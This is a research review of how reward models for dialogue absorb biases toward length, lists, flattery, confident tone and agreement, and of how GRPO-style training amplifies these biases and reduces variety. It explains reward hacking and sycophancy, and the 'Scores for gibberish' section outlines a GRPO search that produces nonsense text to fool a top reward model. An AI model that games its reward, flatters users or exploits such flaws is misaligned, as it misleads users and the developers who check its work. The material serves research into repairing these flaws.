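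In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of loss to train reward models for empathy. Participants rated their own conversations with AI assistants, 672 in all, and one term of the loss was the squared error against those ratings. GPT-4o then produced an empathetic and an unempathetic version of each conversation, and pairwise terms trained the models to score the empathetic version above the original and the original above the unempathetic one. Two of the researchers had decided what counted as empathetic for each kind of task, so the pairwise terms taught the models the researchers' opinions rather than the participants'.

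### Raters who disagree

A reward model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the mean rating. If half the raters give a joking reply a 5 and the other half give it a 1, the model learns to predict 3, the same score as for a reply that every rater gave a 3.

Comparisons lose the same information. If 60% of raters prefer the joke to a serious question, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives a reward difference $d$ of about 0.41. That difference could mean that everyone leans slightly towards the joke, or that 60% enjoy it and 40% find it hurtful. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the majority's preference. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta = 0.1$ and two replies that were equally likely at the start, the joke becomes about 58 times as likely as the question, so of the two, users receive the joke about 98% of the time.

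When raters disagree, a reward model can predict their ratings better if the disagreement depends on something visible in the conversation, such as the user's tone. It can't predict disagreement that comes from the raters' own tastes or politics, because the conversation doesn't show them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that replies on politically charged topics clustered among the pairs that their reward models predicted only moderately well, even when those pairs were in the training data.

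Raters can also agree on a bad rating. Developers often check quality by looking for items on which raters disagree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which such checks would not remove. Tired raters, for instance, may all pick the reply that is easiest to skim.

### How surface features enter the score

If 80% of the winning replies in a dataset are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why high accuracy on held-out ratings is weak evidence that a model judges the reply against the conversation.

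Real reward models can come close to this. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reward model on conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Raters had preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs, and the model predicted their choice 70.1% of the time, only about four points better than a rule that always picks the longer reply. It was right on 86.8% of the pairs where raters preferred the longer reply, but did worse than chance, at 39.3%, where they preferred the shorter one.

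Longer replies may win because raters like length itself, in which case padding would also help a reply win. Or length may accompany something else raters like, since a reply with three useful suggestions is usually longer than a reply with one. The same ambiguity applies to warmth and agreement. A rater may enjoy flattery, or may prefer replies that agree with the user because the user is right.

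It may be impossible to distinguish the feature from the quality of the reply using the ratings alone. Liu and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which the two always rise and fall together, where a reward that uses the feature fits the data exactly as well as one that ignores it. But the policy can change one without the other, because it can add words without adding suggestions.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) identified three causes of undeserved high rewards in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. The first is noise, where errors in the ratings happen to line up with some pattern. The second is natural correlation, where a pattern accompanies quality in accurate ratings. The third is covariate shift, where the policy produces text unlike the text that people rated. They warned that even when a learned reward does very well on data like its training data,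 reinforcement learning can still amplify the undesirable pattern. Their list does not include raters who sincerely enjoy flattery, a problem that collecting more ratings from the same people would not correct.

### Measured biases

Researchers can tell the two causes apart by changing one feature of a reply, keeping the rest and asking people to choose again. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided the verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of three commercial judge models and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preferences.

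Human raters do seem to really prefer lists. When only one of two replies in the training data had lists, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs for lists, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's about 15% of the time, less than for any other feature.

In the training data, replies with jargon won 54.4% of comparisons against replies without it, but they seem to have won because they were better in other ways. When jargon was the only difference between two replies, people tended to prefer the one without it. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of these pairs, and they did the same for vagueness. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

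Reward models chose the flattering version of a reply about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs, so they often differed from people on when flattery is welcome. The judge models chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. However, these people were reading replies to someone else, and the person being flattered might choose the flattering version more often.

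Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so that mistaken preferences would be clear. To test for length bias, they compared a wrong answer to a mathematics problem with two versions of a right one, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older model did no better than chance with the short version but usually picked the right answer when it was long. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

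All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Wrong answers also scored lower with the hedge than without it, so training on these scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues then took only the questions that the reward model got right and added a user's suggested answer to each.

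| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The AllenAI model has the best score in the right-hand column and nearly the worst in the other, so it would have looked excellent in a test that included only users who were right.

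Neither study tested apologies or expressions of sympathy. Shayegani and colleagues found that participants' satisfaction with a conversation correlated with how empathetic they thought the assistant was (0.64), which could lead a reward model to favour warmth. The correlation does not show that warmth caused the satisfaction, since participants who got useful help may have rated the assistant as more empathetic because of it. It also hides large differences between tasks, as participants wanted much more empathy in distressing situations than when learning a skill. A reward model that scores warmth highly in every task will therefore misjudge some responses.

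### What the model memorises

The tests so far used short, artificial exchanges. Verhoeven and colleagues studied conversations of several turns in which the people chatting also rated the replies. The conversations came from two datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs). The researchers trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset, then compared how well it predicted a choice when that choice was in the training data and when it was not. Language models labelled the replies with 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and 23 dialogue acts (what an utterance does, such as asking a question).

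Most of the labelled features mattered more for unseen pairs than for training pairs. On new conversations, the model relied on simple rules that favoured the longer, more complex or more compliant reply. It had to memorise the exceptions, such as refusals that raters had preferred and good one-word answers.

What the reward model memorised depended more on the strength of the rater's preference and on how the dataset was built than on dialogue acts or tone. It memorised pairs with a clear winner, although the capacity would have been more useful for close calls. One might expect this from a loss that keeps rewarding wider gaps between scores. In PRISM, where 21 different models had written the replies, it also learned to recognise the style of the popular ones. In Community Alignment, it learned traces of a second recruitment drive aimed at people with less education. Neither pattern would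 help it judge replies in a new setting. These findings are associations that were not tested by intervening on the model, but a repeat with a larger network led to the same conclusions.

Flattery mattered less than the earlier tests might suggest. Together, the sycophancy labels had little effect on predictions. The model did much worse on unseen pairs in which raters chose a reply that accepted the user's framing without question over one that did not, so it had not learned a general rule that raters prefer such replies.

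### Ratings and agreement

Human raters show only a weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three widely used datasets and finds that preferred replies are somewhat more validating on average, with many ties and large differences between datasets. The widest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate, so much of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for accurate replies to users who are right. A reward model that learns to reward agreement without learning when it is appropriate will overrate it when it isn't.

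A weak push can still matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies of the starting policy. One can see why from the formula for the ideal policy. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's replies to a conversation that agree with the user. For small changes, training shifts that share by about

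$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where the two averages are the mean scores of the replies that agree and of the rest. If 30% of replies agree and they score 0.2 higher on average, then at $\beta = 1$ the share rises by about four percentage points. Halving $\beta$ roughly doubles the rise. No single reply needs an absurd score for this to happen, so developers could miss the problem by reading only the highest-scoring replies.

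### Scores for gibberish

Reward models can produce absurd scores, though. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to search for them. An attacking model wrote ordinary text, and a fixed table turned it into nonsense by replacing every token with a different one. The reward model scored the nonsense, and the attacking model trained on those scores with groups of eight, no KL penalty and no access to the reward model's internals.

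The attack's main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. On 100 test prompts, reference answers by GPT-5 received an average score of 17.5. Nonsense from one version of the attack averaged 33.6, and nonsense from another version, which shuffled the reward model's vocabulary, averaged 43.8. All 800 outputs of the shuffled version scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

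Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text. It gives high scores to particular patterns, which optimisation found. This is an extreme case of covariate shift. A normal dialogue policy would be unlikely to produce such patterns, since it starts from fluent text, has no table scrambling its words and often has a KL penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. But the experiment suggests that a high benchmark rank does not make a reward model safe to optimise against, because the benchmark contains only text of the kind people and language models normally write.

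### ODIN and the Robust Reward Model

*ODIN* gives the reward model two output scores, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. Their sum goes into the usual pairwise loss, so together they must explain the ratings. A second term,

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

pushes the correlation $\rho$ between the quality score and the number of tokens $L$ towards zero, and the correlation between the length score and $L$ towards one. A third term keeps the weights behind the two scores at right angles. After training, the developers throw the length score away and use only $r^Q$ in reinforcement learning.

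*ODIN* reduced the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's $\tau$) from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on the ratings fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies were then trained with PPO or a simpler related algorithm. Eight students compared replies of similar length and preferred those from policies trained with *ODIN*'s reward model to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

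*ODIN*'s correction for length was incomplete. On pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter reply, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than chance. One possible reason is that *ODIN* measures the correlation between reward and length over a batch of replies to many different questions, while a rater, like GRPO, compares replies to the same question. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a different published length correction on five reward models and found that the overall correlation can differ from the correlation among replies to the same question. On a set of general questions, the correction cut the average overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but among replies to the same question, the four newest models now gave higher rewards to shorter ones.

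Liu and colleagues instead change the training data for their Robust Reward Model (RRM), adding two kinds of pair that use replies from other conversations. In the first, only one reply belongs to the conversation, and it is labeled the winner even if the other is longer, better formatted or won in its own conversation. In the second, neither reply belongs, and the pair is labeled a tie. A model that relies on length or bold type gets many of these pairs wrong, so it has to learn to use the conversation. With the easiest additions filtered out, the dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

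Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell 4 points on reasoning questions. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, using each reward model to pick the best and worst of five newly generated replies.

| Reward model | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
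|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 2,416 | 8.02 | 6.33 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.66 | 8.13 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.70 | 7.87 |

Both repairs beat the ordinary model by a wide margin, although neither policy was trained with GRPO. RRM leads on single questions, while ODIN does better on the second turn of MT-Bench, which asks a follow-up question and is the closest of these measures to dialogue.

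RRM has the advantage of not requiring a list of surface features in advance. In one test, Liu and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in a tenth of the winning replies, and RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to pick replies containing it. However, the method targets only features that are visible without the conversation. Agreement with the user's mistake depends on both the reply and the user's message, so borrowed replies provide no examples of it. RRM therefore treats a reply that flatters this particular user as relevant to the conversation.

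### Later repairs

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also finds RRM's added pairs effective, and notes that combining several reward models slows reward hacking but does not prevent it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model write new replies that vary in chosen attributes, instead of reusing existing ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to the reward models' training data in which the losing reply exaggerated one feature. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already chose flattery slightly less often than people did, and the extra pairs moved them further from the human judgments.

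Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from a finished reward model by finding the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to a feature and deleting it. This worked for length, position and expressions of doubt, but not for agreement, because whatever reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had more success by penalising length and sycophancy together during training. The resulting model did better than an ordinary reward model on both, though a model trained with a penalty for only one did better on that one.

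Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and concluded that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another. Most tests score a fixed set of replies, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. Testers can distinguish them by training a policy on the repaired reward and measuring several features of its replies, including those the repair did not target.

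They demonstrated the problem by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using groups of four and four runs per setting. The reward was the score from the Skywork reward model that the gibberish attack fooled, minus a penalty for each token. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty cut the average reply from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the penalty a success. A likely explanation is that hedges add tokens and reward models already score them lower. None of the 30 surveyed works had measured the confidence expressed in a trained policy's replies.

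## How comparison within a group magnifies small score differences and reduces variety

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages don't reflect how far apart the scores were. Suppose a reward model scores four replies to the learner driver 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.70. The standard deviation is about 0.007, and the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.70, 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70 have thirty times the spread and give exactly the same advantages. The first group's scores are so close that changing a word to a synonym might have reversed their order, but they affect the update as strongly as the second group's, which rate one reply excellent and another poor. Software usually adds a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it is far too small to help here.

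In image generation, reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, and normalisation turns the tiny gaps into large advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and identifies it as a cause of reward hacking, because the policy then optimises for whatever separates the scores.

### Four parts of a score

It helps to write the score of reply $i$ as a sum of four terms:

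$$r_i = c(x) + q_i + s_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The first term, $c(x)$, reflects the difficulty of the conversation and is the same for every reply. The second, $q_i$, is the reply's merit. The third, $s_i$, is a surface preference, the amount the reward model adds for length, lists or a confident tone whether or not they make the reply better. The last, $\varepsilon_i$, is random noise. Subtracting the group's mean gives

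$$r_i - \bar r = (q_i - \bar q) + (s_i - \bar s) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon),$$

so only the shared term disappears.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains when dividing by the standard deviation does harm, using a model in which scores consist only of merit and noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. In a group where merit has a standard deviation of 0.20, merit accounts for 94% of the variance in the scores. In a group where that figure is only 0.02, merit accounts for 14%. Division doesn't change these proportions, but it gives both groups the same weight in the update. Without the division, the second group would count about a quarter as much as the first.

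Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Dropping the standard deviation raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test judged by GPT-4o, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts from another benchmark. The change made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was exact. However, it only reduces the influence of groups whose scores are nearly tied. If a reward model strongly prefers long replies, a group with one long reply and seven short ones has a wide spread of scores and keeps its full influence.

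### Noise and consistent preferences

A surface preference affects the policy more over time than random noise does, because it pushes in the same direction at every update while the noise partly cancels out. Suppose the preference contributes 0.01 to each update and the noise 0.05. The noise's total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so after 100 updates the noise has moved the policy by about 0.5 and the preference by 1. After 10,000 updates, the noise has moved it by about 5 and the preference by 100. Having a judge model score each reply several times and averaging the results would reduce the noise but not the preference.

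The same reasoning works for pass-or-fail rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. If a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad responses and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, at random, then the gap in expected reward between good and bad shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

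With both error rates at 20%, $J$ is 0.6, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, aimless drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards.

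Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report controlled experiments from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) on arithmetic problems, in which the checker accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. With an accurate checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the feature was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and when it was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because the extra reward was too small. The loss of accuracy tracked the feature's advantage multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. A stock phrase of sympathy is already common in a dialogue model's replies, so even a slight bonus could make it spread quickly, while a rare quirk would need a larger one.

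The argument that noise is fairly harmless depends on errors being independent. A frozen reward model always gives the same reply the same score, so it repeats any error whenever the policy produces that reply, and it probably makes similar errors on similar replies. Errors that look random in a list of test scores can therefore act as a preference for surface features during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is optimistic about noisy rewards in general, but notes that judge models' errors are neither uniform nor independent.

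Training may also end before the noise has averaged out. In one set of runs with a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Part of that loss may come from the absence of clipping, since restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

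A consistent preference doesn't always build up over training. Within a group, the policy must produce the preferred feature in some replies and not in others, or there is nothing to compare. A preference for long replies in some conversations and short ones in others will partly cancel out. Chance also affects the outcome. When researchers trained ten copies of a model against the same judge on mathematics problems, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

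### Scoring the whole group at once

*CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve the scores themselves. It introduces Comparative Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO for role-play, in which the dialogue model speaks as a character. The paper argues that a judge that sees one reply at a time has no clear standard, and may give the same reply 0.8 on one occasion and 0.7 or 0.9 on another. In CPO, the judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads all 16 replies to a message together and scores them against one another. The program then computes the advantages as usual, including dividing by the standard deviation.

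To test whether joint scoring is more accurate, Ye and colleagues collected five candidate replies for each of 50 dialogues and compared the scores of three judge models with human scores. Joint scoring improved the correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B, which gained the least, was the judge they used in training, where it had to compare 16 replies. The test with five replies doesn't show whether the improvement holds for groups of that size.

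They then trained three models and evaluated them on two Chinese role-play benchmarks, both of which use trained judge models and a roughly five-point scale.

| Model | CharacterEval: before | GRPO | CPO | CharacterBench: before | GRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

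CPO beats GRPO in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.08 in five and by 0.01 in the sixth. The consistent direction suggests a real effect, but it is small and reported without error bars. On CharacterEval, the two models other than Qwen-2.5-7B score the same after CPO as before reinforcement learning, so CPO only avoided the slight loss that GRPO caused. The judge's agreement with people improved greatly, but this seems to have improved the dialogue only slightly.

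In the human evaluation, each pair of models held 50 conversations of 15 turns with a simulated user, and three graduate students chose a winner or declared a tie. CPO won more often than both GRPO and the model before reinforcement learning, but by smaller margins than when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge. The students agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.473, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which Ye and colleagues suggest partly explains the smaller lead. The sample was also small. With 50 conversations, a 60% win rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

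Joint scoring did not remove the judge's preference for surface features such as length. Without a length penalty, replies grew to the 128-token maximum within a few steps, so Ye and colleagues penalized replies longer than 68 tokens. They also used the joint scores to choose pairs for DPO, and Qwen-2.5-7B trained this way scored higher on both benchmarks (3.47 and 3.54) than it did with CPO. But the DPO models' replies tended to reach the 128-token limit, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks' judges favor longer replies.

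Another approach is to discard comparisons that the judge cannot make reliably. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, split each group into pairs and show each pair to the judge twice, with the order swapped. If the verdicts conflict, they treat the pair as a tie and leave both replies out of the update. This removes many near-ties that GRPO would magnify. However, swapping the order does not catch a judge that always prefers the longer reply, so they also give longer winners a smaller reward. The method still counts a slight preference as a full win if the judge is consistent.

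### Why the policy narrows

Even an accurate reward can make a policy less varied, because the policy learns only from replies it samples. In a group of eight, a reply with a 1% probability appears about 8% of the time. When it doesn't appear, the update cannot reinforce it directly, however good it is.

Suppose a policy chooses among whole replies and has a separate raw score, or logit, for each. On average, the update changes a reply's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Replies A and B are equally good and both get a reward of 1, but the policy produces A 40% of the time and B only 10%. The other 50% of its replies are poor and get 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of +0.5, but A's logit rises four times as much. After an update with a step size of 1, A has a probability of 49.7% and B has 10.7%. A has gone from four times as likely as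 B to about 4.6 times as likely, although both get the same reward.

A real network shares its parameters among all replies, so it won't follow this arithmetic exactly. But the example shows that the loss of variety can come from how training optimizes its objective rather than from the objective itself. The ideal policy under a KL penalty preserves the original ratio of probabilities between two replies with the same reward, so A would stay four times as likely as B.

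Near-ties in score can reduce variety further. Once the policy stops producing poor replies, the remaining score differences mostly reflect noise and surface preferences, but normalisation makes them as large as the earlier gaps between good and poor replies. A run of lucky scores can then push the policy towards one kind of reply, so another that is about as good appears in fewer groups and has fewer chances to recover.

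*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) measured a bias of this kind in formal theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks every proof. They trained a model with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs of each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the original model, then checked which had become more likely after training. GRPO often raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely. They call this rank bias. The trained model was much more likely than the original to succeed within 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts it did worse than the original, which still produced unusual proofs.

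They found the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a small network. They suspect it comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into parameter changes. They argue that the GRPO objective isn't the cause, because raising a rare proof's probability by 20% counts as much as raising a common one's by 20% and takes less probability away from other proofs.

Their main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, cuts the reward for correct proofs by up to about a quarter, with larger cuts for more likely proofs. They also found that making several updates from the same batch helps, because the early updates push common proofs past the clip, so the later ones act on the rare proofs. A stronger KL penalty stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but didn't make the rarest correct proofs more likely.

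This remedy suits theorem proving unusually well because a rare proof that passes the checker is as valid as a common one. In dialogue, a rare reply with a high score may be original, or it may score well only because of a flaw in the reward model.

### Variety in chat and role-play

Li and colleagues measured the loss of variety in chat using NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. GRPO reduced the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 5.28 to 2.08. The 70-billion-parameter model started at only 2.95 and fell to 2.31. Before the experiment, it already answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet.

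The share of distinct four-word sequences in the 8B model's answers barely fell, from 93.9% to 92.8%, but the number of answers with different meanings fell by more than half. A developer who measured only repeated phrases would have missed most of this loss of variety. The model also did better on ordinary quality tests, with its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rising from 31.9% to 48.7%.

Cao and colleagues found a similar loss in role-play, using a program that clusters replies to the same prompt by meaning. The table shows both sets of results. The counts come from different measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The last column shows the results after each team added its own reward for variety.

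| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | With a reward for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 5.28 | – | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (chat) | 2.95 | – | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (role-play) | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (role-play) | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (role-play) | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPO reduced variety more than GRPO did in two of the three role-play models, so comparison within a group cannot be the only cause. Any method that samples responses from the policy and reinforces the ones that score well can reduce variety.

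### Rewarding difference

Li and colleagues also tried the unlikeliness reward in chat. The 8B model averaged 3.53 on NoveltyBench, well above the 2.08 with GRPO but still below its starting score. Its AlpacaEval win rate was about three points lower than with plain GRPO. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each reply's quality score by the share of the other replies in the group that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a trained classifier. DARLING restored the lost variety and raised the win rate to 55.2%. The same reward scored 5.49 on NoveltyBench without division by the standard deviation, but only 3.35 when they kept that step.

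In emotional support, repetition is a problem because a distressed person may hear the same comforting formula turn after turn. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, noticed that replies became more repetitive late in GRPO training, and reduced the reward for repetition:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{(1+\tau s_i^{\mathrm{hi}})(1+\tau s_i^{\mathrm{in}})}.$$

Here $s_i^{\mathrm{in}}$ is the reply's average similarity to the others in its group, and $s_i^{\mathrm{hi}}$ is its average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation. The factor $\tau$ is close to 0 when the group's replies average a word or two and close to 1 when they are long, so the penalty barely affects greetings and goodbyes. Suppose two long replies both receive a reward of 2 and have an average similarity of 0.3 to earlier messages. If one has an average similarity of 0.8 to the rest of its group and the other 0.4,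 their adjusted rewards are about 0.85 and 1.10.

The penalty works only while the replies still differ. If all of them are equally repetitive, the formula divides every reward by the same number, and normalising by the standard deviation cancels out that division.

Wang and colleagues report a diversity score of 67.9 after reinforcement learning without the penalty and 78.5 with it, on a benchmark where two language models rate whole dialogues. But the model scored only 62.6 before reinforcement learning, so these figures aren't evidence that the training had reduced diversity. A measure of overlapping words, where lower means more varied, hardly changed, going from 0.156 to 0.151. The benchmark's safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6 with the penalty. Cao and colleagues report that their diversity reward lowered a score for general response quality from 2.81 to 2.60 on Qwen2.5-3B.

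GRPO itself can weaken a reward for variety. An unusual reply earns a bonus for being different, but it also makes the other replies in the group more different, which raises their bonuses and the mean that GRPO subtracts. In a group of two, both replies get the same bonus, so it becomes part of the shared term and disappears. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that a bonus added for pairwise difference keeps only

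$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of its intended weight in a group of $K$ replies. That is a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight, and it never reaches a half. Developers can compensate for this kind of bonus by multiplying it by three in groups of four, but nothing helps in groups of two. If the bonus multiplies the quality score, as in DARLING, no single multiplier corrects the distortion exactly. (Joint scores like CPO's also depend on the rest of the group. But if they act as a ranking, where one reply gains what another loses, GRPO merely strengthens them, by about 7% in a group of 16.)

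Gao and colleagues propose giving each reply credit for its effect on the whole group's reward, which they estimate by recomputing the reward without that reply. They tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to give each answer to survey questions as often as people do. With two samples per question, the model trained with GRPO converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their method reduced the error to 0.08. In open-ended writing with a reward for quality times diversity, the model lost variety in every GRPO run but kept it with their method. DARLING subtracts the group mean as GRPO does and still worked well with groups of eight, so a weakened bonus can sometimes be enough.

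## What happens to responses as a reward model's score rises

A policy can lose variety even when its reward is accurate. If the reward is also flawed, training can leave it with a handful of useless replies that score well. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this result to test the automatic metrics then used to evaluate chatbots, which score replies to a conversation much as a reward model does. They picked metrics whose scores correlated well with human judgement and used each one as the reward to train Blenderbot, an open chatbot, with an actor-critic method. Like PPO, this method estimates the expected reward with a second network.

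The chatbot typically ended up copying part of the conversation back (sometimes changing "you" to "I"), giving the same reply to everything, or filling a template with words from the conversation. One of the fixed replies was "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" This is a reasonable answer to bad news, but the chatbot gave it whatever the user had said.

The table shows scores on Empathetic Dialogues, one of the three collections of conversations in the study.

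| Metric | Blenderbot before | Human replies | Blenderbot after | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLM | 0.087 | 0.264 | 0.333 | the fixed reply quoted above |
| MAUDE | 0.820 | 0.942 | 0.976 | another fixed reply |
| USR MLM | 0.298 | 0.384 | 0.912 | another fixed reply |
| ATT | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.731 | another fixed reply |
| USR RET | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.994 | copying |
| USR FULL | 7.645 | 7.611 | 7.240 | a template |

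Across all three collections, the trained chatbot's replies outscored human replies in 15 of 18 cases. The researchers deliberately selected bad cases by running each experiment ten times and keeping the run with the highest score.

USR FULL is no harder to exploit than the other reward models. Copying the conversation word for word scored 9.617 on it, far above the human replies. USR FULL looks like an exception because training didn't lead the model to copy.

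If a GRPO policy reached a single fixed reply, every group would tie, and only a KL penalty could still pull the policy back.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Deriu and colleagues mainly studied the end result of training, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens during it. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained a policy against each smaller model with PPO and scored the policy's replies with the gold model.

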